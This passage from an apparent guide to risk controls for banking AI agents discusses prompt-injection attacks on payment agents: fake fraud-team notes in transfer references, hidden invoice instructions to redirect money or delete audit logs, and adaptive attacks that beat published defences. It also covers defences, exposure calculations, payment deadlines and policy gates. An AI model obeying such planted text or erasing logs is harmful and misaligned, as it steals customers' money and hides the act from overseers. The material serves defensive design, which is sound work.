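Suppose the reference on the $4,800 transfer, instead of "deposit for flat", were a fake note from the fraud team saying that the payment had passed its checks. A careful analyst would wonder why the fraud team was writing in that field, but the example bank's agent may treat the note as genuine and release the payment. An invoice gives an attacker more room for text, some of which can be in a colour or size that people can't see. EFR gives a hypothetical example in which hidden instructions in an invoice tell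 the agent to delete the audit logs after processing, which would also make the attack hard to investigate.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that control money, describes how an attack of this kind passes from the model's reasoning through its tools to the payment. The attack can succeed even if each part works as designed, because the payment software receives a valid request from a trusted login and cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted it.

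Much of the measurement in this area builds on *AgentDojo*, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. In its banking tests, an agent with 11 tools works on 16 tasks, such as paying a bill from a file. *AgentDojo* places malicious instructions where an outsider could have put them, including the text of the bill and the reference of an incoming transfer. Pairing each task with each of nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker or changing the customer's password, gives 144 banking attacks. Across all its settings, which also include office work and travel booking, the attacks succeeded about half the time against GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, with no added defence.

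Developers have since replaced the models of 2024, so that rate is no guide to current ones. A low rate for a newer model would still need careful interpretation, because a standard set of attacks doesn't adapt to the defence being tested, as criminals who want a bank's money will. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

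### Defences inside the agent, and what they cost

EFR recommends stripping hidden text and anything that resembles an instruction from documents before the agent reads them. This takes little effort and catches crude injection attempts, but Neelou and colleagues point out that filters that look for known patterns miss new wording, and that attackers can also get around models trained to detect injections. They propose wrapping outside text in special tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. This still relies on the model to follow that rule, which the attacker is trying to make it break.

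A stronger defence is to keep the text away from the agent. Ordinary software instead passes the agent *typed fields*, which are values of a fixed kind, such as an amount, a date, an account number or one entry from a short list. A stranger can't put a sentence into a field that accepts only a date. For example, the agent receives "payee added: 6 minutes ago" but never the reference.

An agent that receives only typed fields loses the information in the text. It will handle some cases worse without clues such as "Deposit for flat", which is useful because fraudsters often invent flats to rent. It also can't do tasks that depend on reading text, such as answering a complaint. Typed fields don't protect against false values either, since a thief's account number on an invoice is still a valid account number.

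When the system has to read the text, the bank can give that job to a separate model with no tools. This model reads the invoice and returns only an amount, a due date and an account number, which ordinary software checks before passing them on. Instructions planted in the invoice may still make the model return a wrong amount, but it cannot send money. This setup adds a model call and more delay for every document. It also fails if the model returns a free-text summary, because the summary can carry the planted instructions to the main agent.

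The bank can also have the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything from outside. AgentDojo tested a simple version in which the agent first chooses the tools its task needs and loses access to the rest. This cut the share of attacks that succeeded to less than a tenth without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. But an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, so an attacker can still use planted text to try to change where the payment goes.

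*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a defense that uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, so text in an invoice cannot add a step to it. The second, which has no tools, reads the outside text and fills in values. Separate software runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse, for example, to pay an account number that came from an email.

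In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended agent completed. Neelou and colleagues add that the protection causes delay, increases computing costs, and requires developers to restructure their application around it. They consider this restructuring impractical in many cases, and although they are promoting a rival approach, the point is fair.

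CaMeL suits a request such as "pay this invoice", where the steps are clear beforehand. It is less suited to an agent that investigates suspicious payments, because what the agent finds in the phone's history determines where it should look next. The bank also still has to decide which sources to trust for which values. If its rules let an invoice supply the account number, a forged invoice will still get the thief paid. Requiring a person to confirm every new account number brings back some of the work the bank wanted to automate.

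None of these defences helps against a lie. When a thief holding the customer's phone replies "yes, that's me", the message contains no instruction, and the agent reads it as intended. Both problems are reasons to put limits in a policy gate outside the model, because the gate can refuse a payment however convincing the text was.

### Keep the data confidential

Data can leak through a stolen login, a carelessly kept log file or an agent that follows a planted instruction to send it out. When a bank's agent runs on another company's model, customer details also leave the bank during normal use, in the text the agent sends to that company.

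*Data minimisation* means giving each part of the system only the data its task requires. A scoring model needs data showing whether the customer has paid an account before, but not the account holder's name. Engineers can test whether a field is needed by removing it and measuring how many more frauds get through. If the example bank's catch rate falls by one percentage point, the model misses another 4 frauds a day, worth about $4,000, and the bank can weigh that loss against the harm of a leak. Removing free text from an agent's inputs protects customers' privacy and closes a route for prompt injection.

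*Tokenisation* replaces a sensitive value, such as an account number, with a meaningless stand-in. The same account always gets the same stand-in, so a model can still count how many customers have paid it this week. A separate, closely guarded system keeps the table that links stand-ins to real numbers. The payment software looks up the real number only when it sends the money, and the agent never receives it.

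Fraud detection can work without real customer identities or account numbers. In the data that Carminati and colleagues used, the bank had replaced both with scrambled codes that stayed the same from one payment to the next, and the best detector still caught 96% of ordinary frauds.

If the bank computes stand-ins from account numbers with a public formula and no secret key, an attacker can run every possible number through the formula and look for matches. Even with good stand-ins, a regular salary, a rent payment and a weekly visit to the same shop may be enough to identify someone. Tokenisation doesn't protect the real numbers from an agent that has permission to look them up, so that permission needs its own row in the action inventory.

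Free-text fields are harder to protect because people and agents can write anything in them. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) examines a protocol that lets agents pay for web services. Each payment request sends a web address, a description and a reason to the seller's server and to the company that settles the payment. Any of these fields may contain a customer's name or email address.

Stantchev built a filter that replaces such details before the request leaves, and blocks the payment if the filter breaks. He tested it on 2,000 artificial requests containing 875 personal details. When the filter marked something as personal, it was right 97% of the time, but his combined score for the filter implies that it missed about 17% of the details. Names inside web addresses were especially hard to detect, because they have no surrounding sentence to show that they are names. The filter took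 less than 6 milliseconds for 99% of requests. Having the agent choose the reason for a payment from a fixed list is safer, because it leaves no space to write a name.

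## Measure how quickly an output takes effect and how quickly it can be stopped

If any of these defences fails, the damage depends on how fast the system acts and how long it runs before someone stops it. A bank can measure both before launch by timing four intervals.

*Output to action* is the time between the system's output and the resulting change to a payment or account. It is milliseconds for a fraud model that places holds directly. It is hours for a model that writes a nightly file for another program to read, and someone can still delete the file during that time.

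*Action to finality* is how long the bank has to undo the action. This may be most of a day for a transfer waiting in tomorrow's batch, and it is a few seconds for an instant payment.

The *stopping time* is the sum of two intervals. The first, *first wrong action to detection*, ends when a person or an alarm detects the problem. The second, *detection to halt*, ends when no further wrong action can occur. This may be well after someone presses the stop button, because payments already on their way can still go through.

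The bank can get the first of these times from its own logs and the second from the payment network's rules. It needs a rehearsal to measure the stopping time. Without warning the staff on duty, an engineer could make the system send a run of wrong refunds to an account the bank owns and measure the time until the last one goes out. Three o'clock on a Sunday morning is a good time for the rehearsal, since instant payments run all night and the people who can stop the system may be asleep.

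### Payment deadlines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) sets the deadlines below for instant payments in euros, and the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) sets those for FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment network. The batch figure for ordinary euro transfers comes from Crowdfund Insider's *EU*, a news item on the new rules. The card and wire rows describe usual practice rather than an official deadline.

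| Payment type | How long it takes | When the payer's bank loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Card authorisation | Seconds, while the shopper waits | When the card issuer approves, though a later dispute may recover the money |
| SEPA instant credit transfer (euros) | At most 10 seconds after the payer's bank receives the order | When the payee's bank credits the account, within the same 10 seconds |
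| FedNow (US dollars) | At most 20 seconds from the time stamp on the payment message | When the Federal Reserve Banks record the transfer between the two banks |
| Batch transfer | Usually the next business day, up to three calendar days | When the batch settles |
| Large-value wire | Usually minutes, during operating hours | When the central bank records the transfer |

The time limits in the two instant payment systems start at different points. In the euro system, the ten seconds begin when the payer's bank receives the customer's order, so the bank's fraud check has to fit inside them. FedNow's 20 seconds begin at the time stamp on the message that the payer's bank sends, so the bank can investigate a payment before sending the message without using any of that time.

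The deadline for instant euro payments is so short that a bank usually has to refuse a payment it would otherwise hold. The regulation's preamble describes how this happened with sanctions checks. Banks compared the payer and payee of each transfer with sanctions lists and flagged a very large number of payments, most of them innocent. They rejected these payments because nobody could check them within seconds. Since January 2025, banks offering instant euro payments have had to compare their own customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, instead of during each transfer. Banks can also do some fraud checks before the transfer. For example, a bank can examine a new payee when the customer adds it, which may be days before the first payment.

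The regulation also lets a customer and a bank agree on a later time for a payment, and the ten seconds then start at that time. A company could use this to delay its larger payments by an hour. Euro-area banks have had to let customers send instant payments since October 2025, and banks in the rest of the EU must do so in 2027.

On FedNow, the payee's bank can accept a payment but delay crediting the account if its screening suggests that the recipient may not be entitled to the money. This option, called "accept without posting", normally gives the bank until midnight Eastern Time on the next business day to release the money or send it back. The payment is already final between the two banks, so only the payee's bank can use this time.

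The payer's bank can also ask for the money back. The payee's bank should answer by the end of the next business day, but it can take up to ten business days if it needs to investigate, and it may refuse. A thief can move the money on within minutes, so a bank shouldn't count these requests as a way to undo a payment.

### When the law allows a longer delay

British law gives banks much more time to process payments that look fraudulent. Banks ordinarily must complete a payment by the end of the business day after they receive the order (Lessar and Baxter, 2024). Since 30 October 2024, a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can wait until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. An order received on a Thursday morning could wait until the following Wednesday.

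HM Treasury's draft of *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets a bank delay a payment only if it suspects fraud by someone other than the payer and establishes its grounds by the end of the next business day. The delay may last only as long as the bank needs to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or another bank. The bank must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*.

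The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, noted while consulting on its guidance that the rule allows banks to delay payments but does not require them to (FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024)). The final guidance requires an "objective factual foundation" for the suspicion, according to Better Regulation's *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document* (2024).

A score of 0.93 is probably weak grounds by itself for an automatic hold if six out of seven of the model's flags are wrong. Staff can explain to a customer that the payee was added six minutes earlier and that the bank has never seen the phone before, so the system should record such facts with each hold. The extra days help only if someone contacts the customer during them, which depends on how many analysts the bank has.

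### Calculating exposure

*Exposure* is the most that can be lost before the system stops:

exposure = loss per action × actions per minute × stopping time in minutes, or the total cap if that is lower

Suppose a shop's AI agent issues refunds of up to $500, can make 60 a minute, and takes 20 minutes to stop. Its exposure is $500 × 60 × 20, or $600,000. If software outside the agent limits its refunds to $50,000 a day, exposure falls to $50,000. The agent could reach that cap in 100 seconds, after 100 refunds. Nobody is likely to intervene that quickly, so in this case only the cap limits the loss.

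Like the largest loss in the action inventory, the rate in the formula has to be the highest the software allows, even if the agent normally makes only three refunds an hour. A payment network's limit is a poor substitute for the bank's own. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025) describes the rise in FedNow's maximum from $1 million to $10 million per payment in November 2025. Each bank starts with a limit of $100,000 and can raise it. A bank that raised it to the maximum for one large corporate client, without a separate limit on its refund software, would also have increased the largest payment that software could make a hundredfold.

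The EU regulation entitles customers to set a maximum for instant payments, per day or per payment, but according to its preamble they should be able to change it at any time with immediate effect. This limit protects a customer against a faulty agent at the bank if the agent can't edit the limit. It gives less protection against a thief who has logged in as the customer and can raise it.

Once the agent has sent $50,000 in wrong refunds and reached its cap, honest customers have to wait for theirs until the next day or until staff step in. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use up the cap to make them wait. The cap also has to apply to the total across every copy of the agent, because ten copies with separate $50,000 caps could send $500,000 in wrong refunds. That total must include refunds that the agent has requested but the bank hasn't yet paid, or the agent can exceed the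 cap by sending a burst of requests before the total is updated.

A daily cap does little against a slow fault. If the refund agent wrongly pays $500 once an hour, the shop loses $12,000 a day, well below the cap. After 60 days it has lost $720,000, more than in the fast failure without a cap. Some of the poisoning attacks that Paladini's team simulated lasted about 60 days. Weekly or monthly caps help, as do limits on each recipient.

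FedNow lets banks limit both the value and the frequency of payments, and set these limits separately for different groups of customers (Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*). *Your money, their agent*, by the consultancy KPMG, recommends limiting how fast agents can move money as well as how much. It also warns of transfers kept just below each limit and spread across several payment networks. A bank can catch these only if it adds up transfers across networks.

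### Exposure to wrongly blocked payments

The same formula works for blocking, with customers in place of dollars. The example bank normally stops about 1.4 legitimate payments a minute. If a faulty update raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 5%, it stops about 70 a minute, or 100,000 a day. After 20 minutes, about 1,400 customers have had a legitimate payment stopped. If the fault begins at midnight and goes unnoticed until 8 a.m., the number is about 33,000, or fewer because people make fewer payments at night.

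This fault is easy to detect automatically. The bank's model normally flags about eight payments in five minutes, including legitimate payments flagged by mistake. An alarm set at 30 flags in five minutes would rarely go off by chance, and the faulty update would trigger it in under half a minute. The bank would have to adjust the threshold for busy hours and paydays. An alarm for too few flags is just as useful, because ten daytime minutes without a flag would be very unusual at this bank.

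Missed fraud is harder to detect than wrong blocks. Suppose an update cuts the share of fraud the model catches from 80% to 40% without changing the false positives. Daily flags fall from 2,320 to 2,160, which could look like an ordinary quiet day, while thieves take another $160,000 a day. The bank may find out only when victims complain, and if this takes a week, the extra loss is $1.1 million. Because stopping time varies by fault even within one system, the bank should calculate exposure separately for wrong blocks and wrong releases.

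### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a faulty order router traded for about 45 minutes. The router, which contained no AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

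The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to stop when a counter showed that a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

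On the morning of the launch, between about 8.01 and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them, so Knight missed the chance to fix the fault before it made any wrong trades.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already bought or sold. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others.

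Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up as soon as the market opened. The account collecting the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the router. If the positions had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Knight's main monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several other sources, which made it hard to tell where the unwanted ones came from.

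Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made Power Peg start on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Most of the time Knight took to stop its router came after people had noticed the problem. Better detection at 9.30 would have helped little unless someone was also ready to disconnect the router before knowing what was wrong with it. A bank should allow its staff to disconnect any system that acts on payments before they know the cause of a problem. Finding the cause may take much longer with a scoring model or an agent than it did with Knight's router.

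The unread emails and the unconnected limit are just as relevant to a bank. A warning speeds up detection only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and a limit that is only displayed on a screen does not reduce exposure. Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

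A mistaken payment can lose more of its value than a mistaken share trade. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions when it closed them out, but a bank that sends money to the wrong people may recover none of it. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on controls for firms with direct access to markets (SEC, 2013).

### When a slower design is worth its cost

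A delay can remove exposure if it lasts longer than the stopping time. Suppose the shop makes every refund wait 30 minutes before the money leaves. If staff notice a fault and stop the agent within 20 minutes of the first wrong refund, they can cancel the whole queue and lose nothing. If the wait were only 15 minutes, the money for the first five minutes of refunds would already have left, which is $150,000 across 300 refunds.

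The delay helps only if the shop can detect the fault from refunds still in the queue. If its accounts team spots strange payments only after they leave, the delay just postpones the loss. But few customers will mind waiting half an hour for a refund, so this is usually an easy way to reduce exposure.

Delaying customers' own payments costs more. The example bank's holds can save $320,000 a day and affect 2,000 honest customers, so they are worthwhile if they cost those customers less than $160 each on average. Most short delays probably cost much less, though a few customers may lose far more than the average.

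Delaying every other payment as well would be much less worthwhile. It could stop at most the 80 frauds a day that the model misses, worth $80,000, and it would slow down nearly 2 million honest payments. Even if it stopped them all, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cost each customer less than 4 cents. Most of those frauds would still go through, because nobody would have a reason to check them, though a few victims might realise in time that they had been tricked.

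Delays best suit actions that are hard to reverse and not urgent, such as paying refunds or adding an account to an exemption list. Holds should take effect at once, because a late hold is useless on an instant payment and staff can lift a mistaken one. Releasing a held payment is harder to decide because waiting protects a possible fraud victim but prolongs the harm to an honest customer. For the $4,800 deposit on a flat, it is probably worth taking an hour to phone the customer on a number the bank has held for years, but an hour may be too long for a customer whose house purchase has to complete that afternoon.

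## Turn actions, data and speed into a set of requirements

The bank needs many requirements besides how long a refund or a release should wait. It can work them out by reading its three inventories together, because an action's danger depends on who can trigger it and how much time remains to undo it.

One way to do this is to pair each action with each input that can influence it:

1. For every action the system can take, the bank lists the inputs that can change whether the action happens, or any detail of it, such as the amount or the payee. Two actions that do more harm together, such as raising a limit and sending a payment, count as one.
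2. The bank notes which inputs an outsider can influence. If a language model reads an outsider's free text, the bank assumes that the outsider can choose every detail the model is able to fill in.
3. For each pair, the bank calculates the exposure, in money and in wrongly blocked customers, and checks whether staff can undo the action before it harms anyone.
4. The bank grades the pair. The grade is low if staff can undo every mistake in time. It is high if a mistake can become permanent before anyone stops the system, and either an outsider would profit from it or the exposure is more than the bank has decided it can bear. Everything else is medium.
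5. The system takes the grade of its worst pair. The bank then meets the requirements for that grade or removes the pair, for example by taking away a permission, dropping an input or adding a delay.

An action needs a grade even if no outsider can influence it, because a faulty update can still trigger it. The Financial Stability Board's June draft has firms assess risk before and after they apply controls, which works well here. The first grade determines what the bank has to build, and the second should count only controls the bank has tested.

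### Why an average score misleads

Many risk questionnaires score a system on several questions and average the results. Suppose the example bank scores two systems from 1 to 5.

| Question | Agent that pays suppliers' invoices | Model that picks customers for a loan mailing |
|---|---|---|
| How much private customer data does it read? | 1 | 5 |
| How many customers does it affect? | 1 | 5 |
| How important is it to the business? | 1 | 4 |
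| How complex is it? | 5 | 4 |
| How much text from strangers does it read? | 5 | 1 |
| How quickly can it move money? | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The mailing model has a higher average risk score than the payment agent. It needs good protection against leaks, but its mistakes mostly send letters to the wrong people. Anyone who can email an invoice to the payment agent may be able to make it pay them within seconds, even if the agent can't see any private data. Adding another question on which the agent scores 1 would lower its average further without reducing how much a thief could steal.

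The highest single score would also be misleading. A program that summarises strangers' emails for staff scores 5 for text, but it can't pay anyone. The invoice agent is dangerous because it both reads the text and controls the money, which is why we grade pairs.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also applies to combinations of properties. It is a response to prompt injection, which developers can't yet reliably detect. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something outside itself or communicate externally.

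The mbgsec blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the rule as a welcome hard boundary, and notes that only months earlier AI labs and app developers were claiming that prompt injection could be fixed. A bank can apply the rule from its inventories alone, without relying on uncertain estimates of how often an attack would succeed.

How the rule applies to payments depends on what counts as a sensitive system. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of three overlapping circles, with the overlap of any two labelled "Safe". The better reading is that a payment system is itself sensitive, which gives the invoice agent all three properties, whereas counting only private data as sensitive would put the agent in one of the safe areas. On the better reading, every agent that can pay automatically has the second and third properties, so the rule amounts to keeping outsiders'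 text away from any agent that moves money on its own. That restriction is about right for an agent that can pay new accounts but excessive for one that can only refund $5 to the card originally charged. The rule treats the two alike because it ignores amounts and speed.

The limit to one session is also weak protection at a bank, because an agent may come across a stranger's old payment reference in a session that seems to contain only the bank's own data. The rule doesn't cover accidents like Knight Capital's either.

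Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but insufficient. One of its objections is that relying on human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". That is probably a fair description of an analyst who has to approve three hundred payments a day, but it is too strong for one who approves three large ones. Evoke recommends starting with an inventory and a map of the workflow, which the bank already has by this stage.

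### Scales of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades an agent by its user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs every action. At level 2, the user works alongside the agent, and at level 3, the user only advises it. At level 4, the user is an approver whom the agent involves when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. At level 5, the user can only watch the logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that firms build themselves, adopts this scale and calls for stricter controls at each higher level.

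The scale is less useful for payments. An agent that writes a nightly report and one that sends refunds can both be at level 5. At level 2, the user can take over at any point, but this is little help once an instant payment has gone through. The user is also hard to identify when a fraud model holds a payment, because the customer didn't ask for the hold and no analyst was involved.

Other scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, includes one where a level 1 system can carry out a single automated task. A program that only releases held payments would be at level 1 on that scale and level 5 on the previous one. The same word can also have opposite meanings. The "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of one scale and the user at level 3 of another. If a supplier describes its agent as "level 2", the bank has to ask which scale the supplier is using.

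*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to what a bank needs because it separates autonomy from permission. At A0 a system only observes, at A1 it can propose actions, and at A2 it acts only after approval. At A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate some of its authority to other agents. A bank could set one agent to A3 for holds and A1 for refunds, and limit the size of the refunds it may propose. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

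These levels still leave out how much the system could lose. Agents with limits of $50 and $10,000 can both be at A3, whether or not they read text from strangers and whether a payment takes a second or a day.

### The Financial Stability Board's five factors

The Financial Stability Board ties the amount of human oversight to a system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. All five factors remain in the final text of October 2026, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). In the June draft, *materiality* means how important a use of AI is to the firm's survival, critical operations and legal duties. *Risk* covers anything about the system that could harm the firm or its customers. The draft separates the two because a system that is unimportant to the firm can still cause such harm.

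A model's complexity and explainability are weak predictors of how much damage its mistakes do. The cause of a mistake is harder to find in a complex model, so some repairs take longer, but a simple model can do as much damage, as Bank of America's fraud filter did.

The draft tells firms to consider whether human oversight is feasible, which covers speed indirectly. Its list of risks to assess does not mention whether an action can be undone. The draft also has no formula for combining the factors, so a bank could average them and underrate the invoice agent's risk.

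### One scoring model in four deployments

The example bank could use its scoring model in any one of four ways. The model and its errors are the same in each.

In the first deployment, the model ranks the analysts' alerts, and an analyst decides what happens to every payment. The grade is low as long as no payment is released by default because its alert went unread.

In the second case, the model holds suspicious payments for an hour, and they then go out unless an analyst has stopped them. The model flags about 97 payments an hour, so if each takes ten minutes to review, the bank needs about 16 analysts on duty at all times. A wrong hold usually delays a customer's payment by an hour, and few outsiders would profit from causing one. The grade is medium, provided the bank can tolerate the number of customers whose payments a fault would delay.

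In the third deployment, the bank's rules hold payments and the model releases those with low scores. The grade is high, even though the purpose is to free honest customers' payments, because a missed fraud undoes a correct hold. In the second deployment, a missed fraud leaves the bank no worse off than if it had no model. If the rules hold 150 frauds a day and the model misses a fifth of them, it releases 30, or $30,000 a day at the average amount. If 500 payments are waiting, a faulty update could release them all within seconds, an exposure of $5 million at the $10,000 limit.

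In the fourth deployment, a customer reports a payment as fraud, and the system refunds it immediately if the model gave that payment a high score. The grade is high again. At 60 refunds a minute and a stopping time of 20 minutes, the exposure without a cap is $12 million. Dishonest customers also want a high score here, rather than a low one, because it gets them a refund. One could send money to a friend late at night from a new phone to make the payment look suspicious, then report it as fraud. Tests that cover only low-scoring fraud would miss this.

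| Minimum requirement | Orders alerts | Holds for an hour | Releases rule-held payments | Triggers refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read payments and write a rank | Place one hold per payment, with no power to extend it or freeze the account | Release payments held by named fraud rules, up to a set amount, but never sanctions holds | Refund only the account that paid, once per payment, within limits per customer and per day |
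| Input handling | Reject impossible values | Use a simple written rule when data is missing | Keep the hold when data is missing, and never release because of values the payer alone can set | Use data saved when the payment was made, not the wording of the claim |
| Human involvement | An analyst decides every alert | Analysts review each hold within the hour | A person approves larger releases and checks a sample of the rest | A person approves larger and repeated refunds |
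| Testing | Count the frauds ranked near the bottom | Measure wrong holds on live payments before holds take effect | Try frauds shaped to score low | Try false claims on payments shaped to score high |
| Logging | Score, rank and model version | Also the facts behind each hold and how it ended | Also the rule that placed the hold, in a log the system can't edit | Also the claim, the original payment and the running total, in a log the system can't edit |
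| Stopping | Sort the queue by amount instead | Stop new holds and let staff lift existing ones together | Stop all releases and leave the rules' holds in place | Stop new refunds and cancel those still in a 30-minute queue |

### Which requirements can scale with risk

Fixed lists like this table worry the industry. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, asked the Financial Stability Board to present the lists of controls in its draft as illustrative and optional. GFMA argued that rigid, technology-specific expectations would quickly become obsolete. It also opposed any wording that could require human oversight in every case, because automated checks may work better for low-risk tools.

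GFMA's members would have to pay for the controls, but its example of *micro-segmentation* is a good one. Micro-segmentation divides a network into many small zones so that an intruder can't move easily from one system to the next. GFMA warns that in a large bank, micro-segmentation can cause outages and leave gaps where legitimate traffic has to pass. It would rather authorities specify the outcome, which is to keep intruders from spreading, and let each firm show how it achieves this.

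The Financial Stability Board does not intend its draft to be binding and describes it as a menu. But Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects the practices to influence supervisors, so the industry has some reason to worry that supervisors will treat the menu as a checklist. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has also avoided a fixed list. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the regulator's examples of good practice are illustrative, and firms remain responsible for responding proportionately to each use.

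The Board's draft suggests that agents that execute financial transactions should have restricted direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. This goes too far for a $5 refund, where it would remove the automation and protect almost nothing. The draft also suggests requiring approval by a person, or by two separate parties, above a certain value. This control scales easily because the bank chooses the value. CNA reports that under the final text, firms set their own risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

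Proportionality is difficult to apply because the bank decides which systems are low-risk. GFMA wants each firm to develop its own way of assessing materiality, and a bank could use that freedom to exempt a refund agent from controls because its refunds are small. But the refunds stay small only if something enforces a limit. If the limit is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, an attacker may get past it, so the agent isn't low-risk. A bank therefore can't use a low-risk rating to justify removing the controls that the rating depends on.

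| Requirement | What every acting system needs | What can scale with risk |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | No credential allows an action missing from the inventory | How often engineers test the credentials |
| Limits | Software outside the model enforces them | How high they are |
| Human involvement | Customers can reach someone who can reverse a mistake | How many actions a person approves or samples |
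| Testing | The bank tests each action before it takes effect | How many tests it runs, and whether a separate team runs them |
| Logging | The system can't alter its own record | How much detail the bank records and how long it keeps it |
| Stopping | Staff can halt the system at any hour it runs, without its cooperation | How quickly they must halt it and how often they rehearse |

A small payment firm can afford the middle column, since a cap and an off switch cost about the same whether the system makes ten refunds a day or ten thousand. Most of the expensive items are in the last column. GFMA says firms should judge human oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step exists. By that standard, firms can skip some pointless reviews of low-risk tools, but a bank can't meet the requirement with an analyst who clicks "approve" on everything.

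### When to assess the system again

GFMA accepts that approval before launch is not enough for systems whose capabilities can change afterwards. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board calls for reassessment at regular intervals and after certain events, such as an incident or a decision to use the AI in critical operations. Several smaller changes should also trigger a reassessment if the system acts on payments.

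A new tool or permission adds rows to the action inventory. The change can look trivial when an agent already gives advice and only needs permission to act on it. In a British survey published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out (Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026)). One change to its credentials could let any of those agents act on its own.

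A new data source adds pairs even if the system's powers stay the same. Suppose engineers improve the scoring model by having a language model rate how suspicious each payment reference is. In the release deployment, a thief can now write a reference that causes the language model to give a low rating, which may be enough to release the payment.

The bank must repeat its tests whenever the model version, a threshold or a prompt changes. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the bank needs a way to detect the change, such as running a fixed set of test cases every day.

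A faster payment type can make an old requirement impossible to meet. The example bank's one-hour hold wouldn't fit within the ten-second deadline for instant euro payments. If refunds move from an overnight batch to an instant network, staff no longer have hours in which to cancel them.

The bank needs to redo only the pairs that a change affects, which may take an afternoon for a new threshold. Changes in other systems, such as a new default for unread alerts, are the most likely to go unnoticed. The inventory should therefore list the settings in other systems that each grade depends on, and their owners should have to report any change before it goes live.

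## Enforce limits outside the model

An attacker may get past a limit written into an agent's instructions, so the usual remedy is to let the model request an action and have a *policy gate* decide whether to allow it. The gate is ordinary software outside the model that checks each request against fixed limits and the firm's own records, and refuses any request that exceeds the limits or conflicts with the records. It contains no language model, so the wording of an invoice or a chat message has no effect on it. The gate can also check requests from a fraud model or an old rules engine before they reach the payment system.

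### One refund, check by check

In the earlier example of the shop's refund agent, a customer writes that a coat arrived torn and asks for her $120 back. The agent reads her message, decides she should get the refund, and sends the gate a request with an order number, an item number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The gate then checks the request against the shop's rules in order.

| Check | The shop's rule | The $120 request |
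|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request carries the refund agent's own credential, tied to one customer's login | Valid, and four minutes old |
| Permission | The agent may request refunds and nothing else | It is a refund |
| Amount | At most $500, and never more than the customer paid for the item | She paid $120 |
| Payee | The money goes back to the card that paid | The gate reads the card from the order |
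| Frequency | Three refunds per customer in 30 days, and 10 a minute and $50,000 a day across all copies of the agent | Her first, and $8,300 so far today |
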